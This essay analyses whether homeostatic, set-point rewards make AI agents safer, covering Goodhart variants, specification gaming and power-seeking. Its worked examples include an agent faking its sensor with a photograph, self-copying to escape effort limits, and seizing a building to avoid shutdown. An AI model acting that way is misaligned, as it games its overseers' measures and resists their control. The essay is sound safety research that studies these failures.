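| 2 | 8 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 10 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 14 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 12 | 18 | 8.5 | −3.5 |

More food is better up to the set point and worse beyond it. The reward also depends on the animal's thirst. If its water level were already 10, eating 4 units would cut its drive from 4 to 0, for a reward of 4 instead of 2. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which one need suppressed another in this way; for example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. If n > m > 1, their formula also makes food more rewarding to a hungrier animal and makes the animal avoid risk, since one large deviation is worse than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

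Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising this reward is the same as minimising drive over time, provided the agent discounts the future. Let γ, a number below 1, be the weight of a reward that comes one step later, and let D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on be the drive at each step. The total discounted reward is then

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The agent can't change its starting drive, D₀, so it gets the most reward by minimizing the last bracket, its total discounted drive. The table compares three routes to the set point with γ = 0.9.

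| Drive at the start and after each step | Total discounted drive | Total discounted reward | Total reward without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 2 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 4, 6, 0 | 6 | 3.4 | 4 |

Without discounting, all three routes earn 4, because later falls in drive cancel every rise. A potential-based reward cancels in the same way when a racing boat completes a circle. An agent that did not discount would therefore have no reason to avoid the third route, even if a drive of 6 could kill it.

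Because the agent takes future drive into account, it may act before a shortage occurs. In one experiment, rats received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days, the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. When the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, the rats' temperature rose above normal, which showed that they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do the same.

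The guarantee depends on the agent correctly predicting how an outcome will change its internal state. Animals judge food partly by taste before digesting it, so a calorie-free sweetener can fool them. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, T, to the reward for very tasty food. With squared deviations, a bonus of T for each bite of size K has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). If the set point is 10, the bonus is 4 and each bite adds 1 unit, the agent keeps eating until it reaches 12.

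In the original model, the internal state changes only when the agent acts, so an agent that reached its set point would never need to act again. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) gives the agent a body whose state drifts by itself, as real bodies do when they use up food. The number of paperclips in an office bin also drifts as people take them, so an agent that has to keep the bin stocked can stop only until someone takes more.

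### Several set points in one score

*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, which Pihlakas based on posts from 2017 and 2018, proposes a similar reward for AI systems:

Reward = −Σ wᵢ(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)².

Each objective i has a weight wᵢ and a set point, labelled "target" in the formula. Apart from the weights and the minus sign, the formula is Keramati and Gutkin's drive with n = 2 and m = 1. They reward an agent for getting closer to its set points, while Pihlakas rewards it for being close to them. Keramati and Gutkin prove that both rewards lead to the same behaviour if the agent discounts the future.

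Squaring penalizes large deviations disproportionately. With a weight of 1, an agent whose bin should hold 100 paperclips but holds 90 loses 100 points. Adding one paperclip recovers 19 of those points, while going from 99 to 100 recovers only 1. An agent with several objectives therefore gains most by working on whichever is furthest from its set point, if the objectives have similar weights and take similar effort.

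Suppose an agent has two needs, each with a set point of 10 and a current level of 0, and each unit of effort raises one need by 1. The designers consider the second need slightly more important and give it a weight of 1.1. An agent with a linear score earns 1 point for each unit of the first need and 1.1 for each unit of the second, so if it has 20 units of effort, it spends all 20 on the second need. A homeostatic agent, which minimises squared deviations from the set points, spends 10 on each. With 40 units, the linear agent spends all 40 on the second need, while the homeostatic agent still spends 10 on each and leaves 20 unused.

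The example shows two of the four benefits Pihlakas expects from this design: no single goal takes over, and the agent rests once it has met its goals instead of continuing to search the universe for improvements. But the agent still has to learn the behaviour that is rewarded, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) report in *BioBlue* that language models sometimes behaved like runaway maximisers on homeostatic tasks.

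Another benefit is that the agent can gain only so much, because no score can exceed zero. If the bin holds 90 paperclips and everything else is at its set point, the agent can gain at most 100 points at any one time, however powerful it becomes. Its possible losses have no limit, since deviations can grow indefinitely.

Finally, Pihlakas expects a homeostatic agent to tolerate interruption and changes to its goals, because an agent already near its set points has little to gain by carrying on, at least until one of its variables drifts. Pihlakas regards homeostasis as only one of several properties that a safe agent needs.

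The weights matter most when effort is scarce. If the second need had a weight of 100 and the agent had only 12 units of effort, it would spend 9.9 on that need and 2.1 on the other. Scoring by weighted squared deviations can cause a similar problem in reinforcement learning. *Enhancing reinforcement learning for population setpoint tracking in co-cultures* (2024) describes a system that must hold two populations of microbes at separate set points. With this kind of score, the system can collect reward by bringing only one population closer to its set point, and its learning can stall. One alternative in the paper multiplies together terms for the two populations, so the reward is highest when both are on target.

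Some objectives, such as making money, have no natural set point. For these, Pihlakas recommends a concave utility function, in which each extra unit adds less than the one before. With a natural logarithm, for example, doubling the money always adds about 0.7 points, whether from $100 to $200 or from $200 to $400. Being one paperclip short subtracts 1 point, so at equal weights the agent would refuse to double its money if that left the bin at 99.

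Pihlakas wants safety measures to have diminishing returns too. An agent that valued safety without limit might devote the universe's resources to checking that it had never harmed anyone. The formula can also include objectives such as leaving the surroundings undisturbed. These act as soft constraints, because the agent can accept a small disturbance to advance other goals, but the penalty for a large one quickly becomes too high.

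### Other ways to limit an agent

People sometimes use "satisficing", "diminishing returns" and "constraints" to mean roughly the same thing as a set point, but agents built on them behave differently. In the table, each design has the same two needs. The satisficer accepts any plan that earns at least 11 points on the linear score. The agent with a hard constraint must bring the first need to at least 10, and then raises the second as far as it can.

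| Design | With 12 units of effort | With 40 units of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score, weights 1 and 1.1 | 0 and 12 | 0 and 40 |
| Squared deviations, weights 1 and 1.1 | 5.8 and 6.2 | 10 and 10, with 20 unused |
| Diminishing returns (logarithms), weights 1 and 1.1 | 5.7 and 6.3 | 19 and 21 |
| Satisficer | Any plan worth 11 points, such as 0 and 10 | Any plan worth 11 points, including 0 and 40 |
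| Hard constraint on the first need | 10 and 2 | 10 and 30 |

Diminishing returns balance the two needs in almost the same way as squared deviations do, but the agent never stops. The satisficer may stop early, but its rule allows it to neglect the first need or produce far too much of the second. The hard constraint protects one need completely at the other's expense. If the agent had only 8 units of effort, no plan would satisfy the constraint, and the rule wouldn't rank the failing plans, though squared deviations would.

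A set point also differs from a minimum level. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for both. The set-point formula penalises distance from the set point in either direction, while the minimum-level formula penalises only shortages, on the grounds that an animal that has eaten well does not try to make itself hungry again. Under the minimum-level formula, an agent with 40 units of effort would score the same with 10 and 30 as with 10 and 10. Pihlakas wants agents to actively avoid excess, and considers this a stricter requirement than mild optimisation.

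Keramati and Gutkin suggest an experiment to test whether an animal only tries to keep a substance above a minimum or aims at a set point. The animal gets 1 gram of the substance each time it presses a lever, and after an hour the dose falls to an eighth of a gram. If it is keeping above a minimum, it should move straight to a faster, steady rate of pressing. If it is aiming at a set point, it should wait as long as usual, find that one press leaves it far short, and press several times in a burst before settling down.

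### Rewards that shrink with success

In 2022 the researcher Beren Millidge proposed a more general way to give AI systems homeostatic goals. Designers would take an ordinary reward and add negative feedback, so that each success makes the next one less rewarding. For example, an assistant might earn 10 points for the first report it writes in a day, 8 for the second, 6 for the third and 4 for the fourth. If testing software always earned 5 points, the assistant would switch to testing after three reports. If it kept writing reports instead, the sixth would earn nothing and any further report would lose it points.

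Millidge wants to stop an agent before it reaches situations in which nobody has checked the reward, which is where the extremal variant of Goodhart's law causes harm. This works only if the reward shrinks soon enough, so designers have to tune how fast it falls and estimate when the agent has gone too far. Millidge notes that evolution has solved this problem better for thirst than for hunger. People rarely harm themselves by drinking too much water, but many overeat when rich food is plentiful.

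Millidge also concedes that a changing reward of this kind can be rewritten as a fixed one. The value of a meal changes with hunger, but the rule that gives its value at each level of hunger stays the same. If the agent's state includes its hunger as well as its surroundings, the reward is a fixed function of that larger state. Millidge therefore attributes the safety benefit to the negative feedback, which works the same way in either description.

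Ávila Pires and colleagues train agents with a larger state of this kind. They add a "stock", a running record of past rewards plus a starting value that the designers choose. To make an agent collect exactly three apples, the designers start the stock at −3, add 1 for each apple and penalise the stock's distance from zero. Starting the same agent at −2 makes it collect two. Without the stock, the designers might have to train a separate agent for each number of apples.

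A homeostatic agent can therefore still be a maximiser, with only the shape of its score changed. Designers who distrust maximisation have to change how the agent chooses. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* takes that approach, and argues that people must hard-code the decision procedure because training might produce a maximiser instead.

The other concession is that someone can exploit shifting preferences by trading with the agent at different times. Suppose an agent values a tin of soup at $1 after lunch and at $8 by evening. A trader could buy the tin for $1 in the afternoon, sell it back for $8 in the evening, and repeat this every day until the agent eats the soup. Millidge thinks such losses are tolerable because the trader has to wait for the agent to get hungry again. Omohundro's traveller, who preferred each of three cities to the next in a circle, could lose money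 at a rate limited only by the speed of the car.

The trade works only on an agent that ignores its future hunger. Keramati and Gutkin's agent counts the evening's drive when it decides in the afternoon, so it would turn down the $1. But it does this by planning ahead to maximise a fixed score, which also gives it a reason to keep soup in the cupboard.

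## Whether homeostatic goals prevent specification gaming and Goodhart failures

A set point gives an agent a reason to stop, which helps if the agent was going wrong by never stopping. Among the standard cases of specification gaming, only the boat race is clearly a failure of this kind. With a set point of 20 hits on the green blocks, the boat would have circled until it reached 20 and then had no reason to hit another. It still wouldn't have finished the race, but the set point would have limited the reward it could get from the loophole.

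In the other cases a set point would have changed little, because the agents reached an acceptable score in unintended ways. Flipping the Lego block raised its bottom face about as high as stacking would have, so it would also have met a set point for that height. The bucket in the tomato task only had to make every tomato look watered, and the robot that hovered in front of the camera only had to look as if it held one object.

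The effect on Goodhart's law depends on the variant.

### Stopping before the extremes

The best argument for set points comes from the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation pushes a proxy far beyond the range where anyone has checked it. In the discussion under *All I know is Goodhart*, a reader gives an example with two goods, x and y. Someone's true objective is x + 2y, but they have never noticed that y matters because it has always been 10. They have seen x vary between 1 and 4. It is now 2, and they decide to increase it, not knowing that x and y draw on the same pool of 20 units.

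| Level of x | What remains of y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (now) | 10 | 22 |
| 4 (highest seen so far) | 10 | 24 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 15 | 5 | 25 |
| 20 (maximum) | 0 | 20 |

Maximising x leaves this person worse off than doing nothing. Any set point between 2 and 18 would leave them better off, even though they still don't know about y.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) says that "typical" outputs avoid extremal failures, while optimising too hard leads away from what is typical. A set point of 4 requires only a level that people have already seen. It is safe here, but it gives up six of the eight points they could have gained.

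Finding the best set point is much harder. The reader who commented on Armstrong's post points out that knowing the proxy omits exactly one good and the pool is limited would not be enough. If the pool were already fully used, increasing x at all would be a mistake, and if the pool were vast, there would be no reason to stop at 10. But designers who use set points only need a level below the breaking point, and they can often get one from past experience. They don't have to locate the breaking point itself, and Maier and colleagues think nobody can do that in advance.

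An agent can still reach a familiar score through a plan no one has seen before. For example, it could keep exactly 100 paperclips in the office bin by taking them from every desk in the building.

### Aiming at a noisy reading

The regressional variant arises from ordinary noise. In the earlier model, where the true value and the error both have variance 1, an option's expected true value is half its reading. If designers want a true value of 2 and the agent picks an option with a reading of 2, they get a true value of 1 on average.

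This shortfall doesn't grow as the agent searches more options. An agent that aims for a reading of 2 falls short by 1 whether it searches a thousand options or a million. A maximiser's best option falls short of its reading by 2.3 when it searches a thousand options and by 3.4 when it searches a million.

*Embedded Agency* says this variant is the easiest to beat and that the fix is to "just use Bayes", meaning correct each reading for its expected error. That correction doesn't change a maximiser's choice, but an agent with a set point should now look for an option that reads 4. If the error had a variance of 4, the agent should look for a reading of 10 instead, so the designers need to know how noisy the sensor is.

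Repeated measurement also helps. If the agent averages nine readings of each option and picks one with an average of 2, the expected true value is 1.8. This works only if the errors in the readings are independent, so averaging would not correct a camera that always counts three paperclips too many.

A moderate target has a further advantage when errors are heavy-tailed. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, options that score 4 have an average true value of about 1.4, compared with 0.15 for those that score 20 or more.

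### Readings that somebody can control

If a candle is placed under a thermostat, the furnace will stay off while the rest of the house freezes, because the thermostat regulates only the temperature at its sensor. An agent that could plan might light the candle itself to keep the sensor at the set point.

This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law, which doesn't depend on maximisation. Manheim and Garrabrant model three ways an intervention can break the link between a measure and a goal. In two of them, the person in charge sets a variable to "a specific value", and in one of these the variable is the measure itself. A set point likewise gives an agent a specific value to aim for.

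A homeostatic agent would therefore score very well by using the photograph of 100 paperclips. Under a squared penalty, an honest agent that lets the bin fall to 97 before each delivery loses 9 points, while an agent that uses the photograph loses none. Adding a set point for spending could make the problem worse, because a photograph is cheaper than paperclips.

Pihlakas argues that having several objectives makes Goodhart failures more likely only if the objectives are unbounded and the agent adds them up linearly. This seems right for failures in which one objective crowds out the others. But each extra objective needs a sensor, which the agent could tamper with.

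A set point limits what an agent can gain by tampering. An agent rewarded for the highest possible count could use a photograph to fake a million paperclips, whereas the homeostatic agent would gain only the 9 points it would otherwise lose. That gain grows when the agent can't reach the set point honestly. If a strike at the supplier left only 40 paperclips in the bin, the photograph would save 3,600 points at each reading. The language models in *Instrumental Choices* also took most of their shortcuts when they couldn't finish the job by the official route, though they had no homeostatic score.

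In the adversarial variant, someone else controls the sensor reading. Suppose an agent has two equally weighted needs, each at 4 with a set point of 10, and 4 units of effort to divide between them. It should put 2 into each, but if someone makes the first sensor report 0, it will put all 4 into the first need. An agent with a linear score would ignore the false report, because its reward for each unit doesn't depend on the current level. A homeostatic agent responds to whichever need seems most urgent, so anyone who can fake an emergency can direct it. Pihlakas lists this among the risks of the design and adds that an adversary could also create a real emergency.

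The damage may still be smaller than with a maximiser. A supplier who steals 30 paperclips from the bin each night can sell the agent only 30 replacements each morning. An agent that maximises paperclips would keep buying even without any theft.

A moderate target can even defeat one of Manheim and Garrabrant's adversaries, the contractor who filtered a manager's proposals. The filter worked because the manager chose the highest forecasts, which were mostly too optimistic. If actual profits were spread evenly around their average, a manager who chose an average forecast would be as likely to get a pessimistic forecast as an optimistic one. The contractor would then gain nothing, but few managers want average profits.

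### What designers still have to get right

Compared with an open-ended score, a homeostatic goal requires an extra number for each quantity.

| What designers must specify | Example of a mistake at the bin |
|---|---|
| Quantities | The goal covers paperclips and spending but leaves out staff time |
| Set points | Someone types 10 instead of 100 |
| Weights | The agent tolerates an empty bin to save a few dollars |
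| Sensors | The camera counts bent paperclips |
| Period | The score uses the yearly average, so the agent keeps 200 paperclips for six months and none for the other six |

Some of these mistakes do more harm than others. In the next table, people want each of two needs to be at exactly 10. Both start at 0, and the true loss is the sum of the squared deviations from 10.

| Objective | Result with 40 units of effort | True loss | Result with 400 units of effort | True loss |
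|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set points correct | 10 and 10 | 0 | 10 and 10 | 0 |
| First set point is 14 | 14 and 10 | 16 | 14 and 10 | 16 |
| Second need left out | 10 and 0 | 100 | 10 and 0 | 100 |
| Linear score, weights 1 and 1.1 | 0 and 40 | 1,000 | 0 and 400 | 152,200 |

A set point that is wrong by 4 results in a loss of 16 points. Leaving a need out is more serious, because the agent gives that need nothing, just as a maximiser would. Neither loss grows as the agent becomes more capable.

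Both results assume that the agent can reach its set points. If a set point is out of reach, the agent acts as a maximiser again. For example, if someone entered 1,000 as the set point for the first need, an agent with 40 units of effort would use them all on that need and none on the other. Pihlakas warns of this case, in which pursuing an impossible target harms objectives that the designers specified correctly.

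An omitted need can also suffer when it competes with the listed ones for resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that if optimisation converges, it drives every omitted attribute to its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a listed one. The proof assumes that more of each listed attribute always improves the score. An agent that has reached its set points gains nothing from this exchange, so the theorem doesn't apply.

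One of their examples shows how much then depends on the numbers. A recommender system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers' objective covers only revenue and engagement. The table adds set points to this example and assumes that no attribute can fall below zero.

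| Goal for revenue and engagement | Level each reaches | Room left for each of the other two | Highest possible true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As high as possible | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Set point of 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Set point of 7 | 7 | 1 | 16 |
| Set point of 8 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

A set point of 5 allows the best possible outcome, but nothing in the objective makes the system choose well among the outcomes it allows. Keeping a drifting quantity at its set point also takes constant work. If staff take 30 paperclips a day, the agent will keep using steel and money to replace them, even when those resources are needed elsewhere.

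One of two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is for the agent to keep every omitted attribute constant. Any improvement in its score would then be a real improvement. Pihlakas's suggested objective of leaving the surroundings undisturbed has a similar aim. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this remedy to remain difficult, because there are presumably many omitted attributes and nobody knows what they are.

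The other remedy is for people to revise the objective regularly so that it always covers what they currently care about most. Squared penalties do part of this automatically by moving effort to the listed need furthest from its set point, but people would still have to add any missing needs. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, revision works if the agent doesn't waste resources, doesn't change the world faster than people can react, and lets them revise the objective. An agent that stops at its set points may give people more time to notice needs they left out.

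### Whether a few set points carry enough information

Marklund and colleagues prove a minimum on how much information a safe proxy must contain. The minimum applies whatever the proxy's shape, so it should cover homeostatic goals too, though this is an inference because they don't discuss set points. Their theorem requires that there be a highest-ranked outcome, a next-highest and so on, with ties allowed. A goal of minimizing the sum of squared deviations from the set points meets this condition if the sensors report whole numbers or round to a fixed number of decimal places.

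A homeostatic goal also carries very little information by this standard. Ten set points and ten weights, stored as 32-bit numbers, take up 640 bits. A megabyte of code to define the quantities would add about 8 million bits, which is still far less than the 2.3 billion required in the earlier numerical example.

Because of the missing information, a great many possible worlds tie for a perfect score. Any world with a bin of 100 paperclips, modest spending and little noise gets one, including some that would be terrible to live in. In the theorem, the agent breaks ties by the options' order on an arbitrary list, so it has no tendency to avoid the terrible ones.

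Several of the theorem's assumptions could fail, and the rule for breaking ties matters most for set points. An agent that broke ties by choosing the plan that changed the least would probably just order paperclips. To apply this rule, it would have to compare each plan with what would have happened anyway, which depends on the environment. The theorem covers only rewards that designers fix before the agent learns about its environment, so it wouldn't cover this agent.

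The assumption that outcomes are good or bad independently of one another is doubtful here too, since a few well-chosen set points, such as keeping the air at its usual 21% oxygen, might rule out a large share of possible disasters.

Finally, the theorem assumes an agent that knows its environment and finds the exact maximum. Present systems train for a limited time and then usually run with fixed parameters, and Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when such systems are safe to future work. The theorem also doesn't cover set points that designers change after seeing what the agent does. It gives good reason to doubt that the shape of the score alone can make an extremely capable agent safe, but it doesn't show that a less capable homeostatic agent would cause a catastrophe.

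### Hedging between possible objectives

Designers may have several ideas about what people want without knowing which is right. Armstrong has studied a simple case in which a robot can stand on a left square or a right square, with one square between them. Only one of the two outer squares is worth 1 point a turn, and the robot assigns a 50.1% probability to it being the left one. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever.

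Armstrong argues that this isn't a Goodhart failure, even though a difference of 0.2 percentage points has made the right square irrelevant. The robot would waste turns in the middle if it walked back and forth, and before anyone knew which square it would favour, a supporter of either square would have agreed to let it pick the likelier one and stay there.

The best policy changes if returns diminish. Armstrong supposes that after n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1). This value falls slowly, to about 0.3 after 10 turns and 0.13 after 1,000. The robot's best policy is still to keep returning to both squares, as long as it gives both possibilities some chance and discounts the future. Even if it were 90% sure of the left square, after about 3,000 turns there, the expected value of another turn would be lower than that of a first turn on the right, ignoring the walk.

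Set points have the same effect, but more strongly, because the gain from each extra unit falls to zero. In the example with two needs, suppose the agent is 90% sure that people care only about the first need and 10% sure that they care only about the second. If it has 12 units of effort, its best choice is to put 9.2 into the first need and 2.8 into the second. With a linear score, it would put all 12 into the first.

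Armstrong thinks this partly explains why people fear Goodhart's law. We know our own values have diminishing returns, so twice as much friendship would not make up for a world without fun, but we tend to analyse the problem with linear rewards.

A reader replied that the rate at which returns diminish may be hard to infer, and that a wrong rate could lead to milder versions of the same failures. Hedging also works only among the possibilities an agent considers. Armstrong says the worst case is that the true objective isn't among them, and that solving this is probably the most important problem in the area.

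### When the food changes

Hunger is a homeostatic drive, yet many people become obese. Millidge concedes this and attributes it partly to imperfections in the mechanism and partly to modern food, which has more calories and tastes better than the food people evolved with.

Each change defeats the feedback in a different way. Tastier food raises the level at which an agent stops eating, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model. Richer food could do harm even if it tasted the same. If an animal's fullness depended only on the volume it had eaten, and its food became twice as calorie-dense, it would stop at the same level of fullness but take in twice the calories.

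The second case shows that the argument about extremes is incomplete. A set point keeps an agent from pushing a measure to unfamiliar values, but the world can change while the measure stays the same. The relationship between fullness and health then breaks down even at an ordinary level of fullness. Thirst may work better than hunger simply because water hasn't changed. Designers would have to notice such changes and adjust the set point or replace the sensor.

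Pihlakas would probably accept much of this, having told a critic that homeostasis is necessary for safety but not sufficient. The possibility that a homeostatic agent could cover its camera with a photograph does not refute that view, but it does count against presenting set points as a general answer to specification gaming.

Pihlakas argues that homeostatic goals are necessary mainly because many of the things people need have a best level, so an objective that treats more of them as always better is inaccurate from the start. A heating system told to make a house as warm as possible will do harm even with a perfect sensor and no loopholes. The argument is weaker for objectives such as saving lives, where people do want more. For those, diminishing returns, a limit on effort or an early end to training might keep an agent away from extremes without a set point.

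## Whether homeostatic goals remove the reasons to seek survival and power

A homeostatic agent whose set point is 100 paperclips has no use for a 101st. But a power cut could stop it from replacing any it loses, so it might want a backup battery as much as any other agent would. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* predicts that such an agent will tolerate interruption, since it gains little by continuing when it is near its set points. Whether this is right depends on how the agent responds to the risk of moving away from them later.

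### Making sure of 100 paperclips

Bostrom raised the classic objection in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his example, a superintelligent agent is told to make exactly one million paperclips. It makes them but can't be completely certain that it has, because it may have miscounted or its memories may be false. As long as it gives these errors any probability above zero, checking again raises its expected score slightly, and so does building more computers to do the checking. A fixed number of paperclips therefore doesn't limit how much effort the agent puts into the task.

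The objection applies to agents that maximise their expected score, which can include agents with set points. Suppose the office bin holds 100 paperclips, and there is a 1% chance that something will empty it for the day. If the penalty is the square of the deviation, an empty bin loses the agent 10,000 points, so its expected loss is 100. Each safeguard, such as a lock or a spare box, halves the remaining risk. The first gains the agent 50 points, the second 25 and the third 12.5. The agent keeps adding safeguards until the next one would gain too little to justify the effort.

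| Cost of each safeguard | Safeguards added for one day | Safeguards added for 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4 | 14 |
| 0.001 points | 16 | 26 |
| Nothing | No limit | No limit |

If each safeguard carries an effort penalty of 5 points, the agent stops after four, because a fifth would gain only 3.1 points. If the penalty is close to zero, the agent adds many more. The effort penalty makes the agent stop, while the set point only determines how much it stands to lose.

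If the bin has to stay full for 1,000 days, and each safeguard lasts that long, every safeguard is worth a thousand times as much. The agent would add only ten more, because each one halves the remaining risk and leaves less for the next to remove. The longer period matters more for measures that use up many points. The agent would give up at most 100 points to remove the risk completely for a single day, but up to 100,000 to remove it for 1,000 days, which might be enough to justify something drastic.

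A deadline can help. Gallow's agent, which has to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, has no time to make itself cleverer first. But after the delivery it could still spend enormous resources on checking that the milk arrived, in case it had to try again. If the instruction were to deliver the milk within ten minutes, nothing the agent did after those ten minutes could change the result, so further checks would be worthless.

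Drastic measures also carry risks. Suppose the agent could remove every other danger to the bin by seizing control of the building, but there is a 10% chance that people would stop the agent and take the bin away for good. The table gives the expected number of days the bin would be empty under each plan.

| Plan | One day | 1,000 days, if ordinary setbacks last a day | 1,000 days, if ordinary setbacks are permanent |
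|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on quietly, with a 1% risk each day | 0.01 | 10 | 901 |
| Seize the building | 0.1 | 100 | 100 |

Seizing the building is the better plan only in the last column, where the daily risks accumulate and the agent can't recover from any of them. An agent can't recover from permanent shutdown, so one with a long-term goal has more reason to guard against shutdown than against an occasional theft. A more capable agent might find safer ways to carry out either the seizure or the quiet plan, so greater capability doesn't always favour seizure.

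An agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible would gamble far more readily. If a takeover could bring it a trillion paperclips, even a 1% chance of success would be worth 10 billion on average. The homeostatic agent gains nothing from paperclips beyond its set point, so it has no reason to gamble for more, though it still has a reason to protect what it has.

### Handing the work to a harder worker

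An agent that stops because effort is unpleasant has a reason to get somebody else to make the effort. Steven Byrnes made this objection in a comment on Pihlakas's post (*All of Steven Byrnes's Comments + Replies*). He imagines a lazy agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. It won't build a fortress around the bin for a tiny gain in certainty, but it could rent computing time, copy its own program and remove the laziness from the copy. The copy would then work tirelessly to make the paperclips ever more secure.

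In the one-day example, adding four safeguards takes the agent 20 points of effort and leaves an expected loss of 6.25, for a total of 26.25. If making the copy takes 5 points and removes nearly all the risk, the total is only about 5, so delegating saves the agent about 21.25 points. A lazier agent, for which each safeguard and the copy took 10 points, would save about 32.5.

Pihlakas agreed that this could happen but replied that delegation has drawbacks. The original agent remains responsible for whatever the copy does, and a fortress might harm its other objectives. A properly built copy would share those objectives and stop building walls when something else needed attention more. The task may also end, because people usually want 100 paperclips for some purpose, and once an authorised person has taken them away there is nothing left to guard.

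In the example, the agent saves 21.25 points by delegating, so it should do the work itself if it expects the copy to cause more than 21.25 points of damage to its other objectives. This deters delegation only if the damage counts against those objectives. Byrnes had already pointed out that the other objectives needn't compete for the agent's time, since it could eat lunch while the copy built the fortress. Legal responsibility is limited in the same way, because it restrains only an agent that cares about the consequences or that people can still hold to account.

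*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, extends the objection to agents that don't mind work. Such an agent might still build a harder-working mind if that was about as easy as doing the job. Developers could penalise excessive effort in training, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to be a superficial fix that fails at superintelligence. They think a plan to push the world in some direction is simpler and more stable than a plan to push only a little and never build anything that pushes harder. They also expect companies to avoid lazy agents because such agents are less profitable.

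This is a forecast based on the lessons they draw from past research. It seems more convincing for laziness than for set points, since "keep this at 100" is also a simple instruction, and Pihlakas distinguishes homeostasis from laziness. A homeostatic agent may work very hard when a quantity is far from its set point. But simplicity doesn't solve the fortress problem, because a fortress also helps the agent keep the bin at 100.

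Yudkowsky and Soares add that an agent with one satisfied preference and one unsatisfied preference is still unsatisfied. An agent could reach nine set points and still have an open-ended tenth objective to pursue. Pihlakas concedes that some instrumental objectives, including protection against future risks, may have no upper limit. Diminishing returns would make each extra piece of protection less valuable, but the agent would still stop only if more protection had a downside for it.

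### A maximiser in disguise or a weak agent

In an online discussion of homeostatic agents, a critic argued that an agent that acts to reduce the chance of future imbalance, or to stay in balance for longer, is effectively a maximiser. The critic also argued that an agent that only corrects imbalances as they occur probably isn't powerful, because power means being able to steer distant parts of the world towards a chosen state.

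The critic allowed that a designer could deliberately give an advanced planner short-sighted goals. But the critic thought ordinary training was less likely to produce such an agent, because training that gave an agent no ambitions would also fail to teach it to plan.

The person defending homeostatic agents suggested an intermediate design, in which the agent would predict its future readings and act whenever a prediction fell outside an acceptable range. It would stop reducing the risk of imbalance once that risk was acceptable. The drive to reduce this risk would also be only one of several, and the defender saw no pressure that would give it priority over the others.

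An agent like this is possible, and it would behave differently from a maximiser. At the bin, it might tolerate a 0.1% risk of running out. Four safeguards would cut the risk from 1% to about 0.06%, and the agent would then refuse a fifth that a maximiser would accept, even if it used no resources. However, the designers must also decide what period the 0.1% covers. If it covers the risk of any failure in 1,000 days, the agent needs 14 safeguards. If it can't find enough ordinary ones, it has a reason to look for drastic ones, just as an agent with an unreachable set point behaves like a maximiser.

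The critic replied that a maximiser's goals needn't be simple. An agent with complicated goals could still pursue them so hard that it destroyed everything else, and people often pursue money and power this way. The defender thought most people were better described as homeostatic. A landlord wants rent to buy things they need, and might stop seeking it if those needs were met. A political party needs more votes than its rival, and may not care about winning every vote. The defender made an exception for some corporations, whose demand for resources doesn't fall as they acquire more.

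Another participant argued that competition between AI systems would favour those that tried to survive. The defender agreed, but saw no reason why survivors would also need an arbitrary open-ended goal. That may be a good answer to the claim that advanced agents will turn the universe into paperclips, but the defender still accepts that the successful homeostatic agents would be trying to survive.

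The dilemma is too strict because an agent can plan ahead without reducing every risk as far as possible. But the critic was right that planning brings instrumental goals back. An agent that considered only the present reading would have no reason to buy a battery until the power failed, when it could no longer buy one.

### Satisficers and quantilisers

An agent that stops at an acceptable level of risk is a kind of satisficer. Alexander Turner extended the power-seeking theorem from maximisers to satisficers and many other agents, which makes it easier to see how much the theorem can establish. Critics of the theorem include Thorstad (*What power-seeking theorems do not show*, 2024).

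In the earlier example, an agent could be off permanently or enter a library with a workshop next door. The three outcomes were worth 1, 2 and 3 points, in an unknown order. Now suppose the agent chooses at random between the outcomes worth at least 2 points.

| Off | Library | Workshop | Acceptable outcomes | Chance of staying on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off, library | ½ |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off, workshop | ½ |
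| 2 | 3 | 1 | Off, library | ½ |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Library, workshop | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Library, workshop | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Off, workshop | ½ |

Averaged over the six rankings, the satisficer stays on two-thirds of the time, the same as a patient maximiser. The average is also two-thirds for an agent that always picks the worst outcome, one that picks the outcome worth closest to 2 points, and one that ignores the points and picks at random.

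Turner's result covers any rule that depends only on the expected scores of the options. In Turner's view, the danger comes from how easily a change of goal redirects the agent. For each goal that leads the agent to prefer being off, swapping the values of the outcomes produces other goals that lead it to prefer a room. This happens however hard the agent pursues its goal, so replacing a maximiser with a satisficer doesn't change the average.

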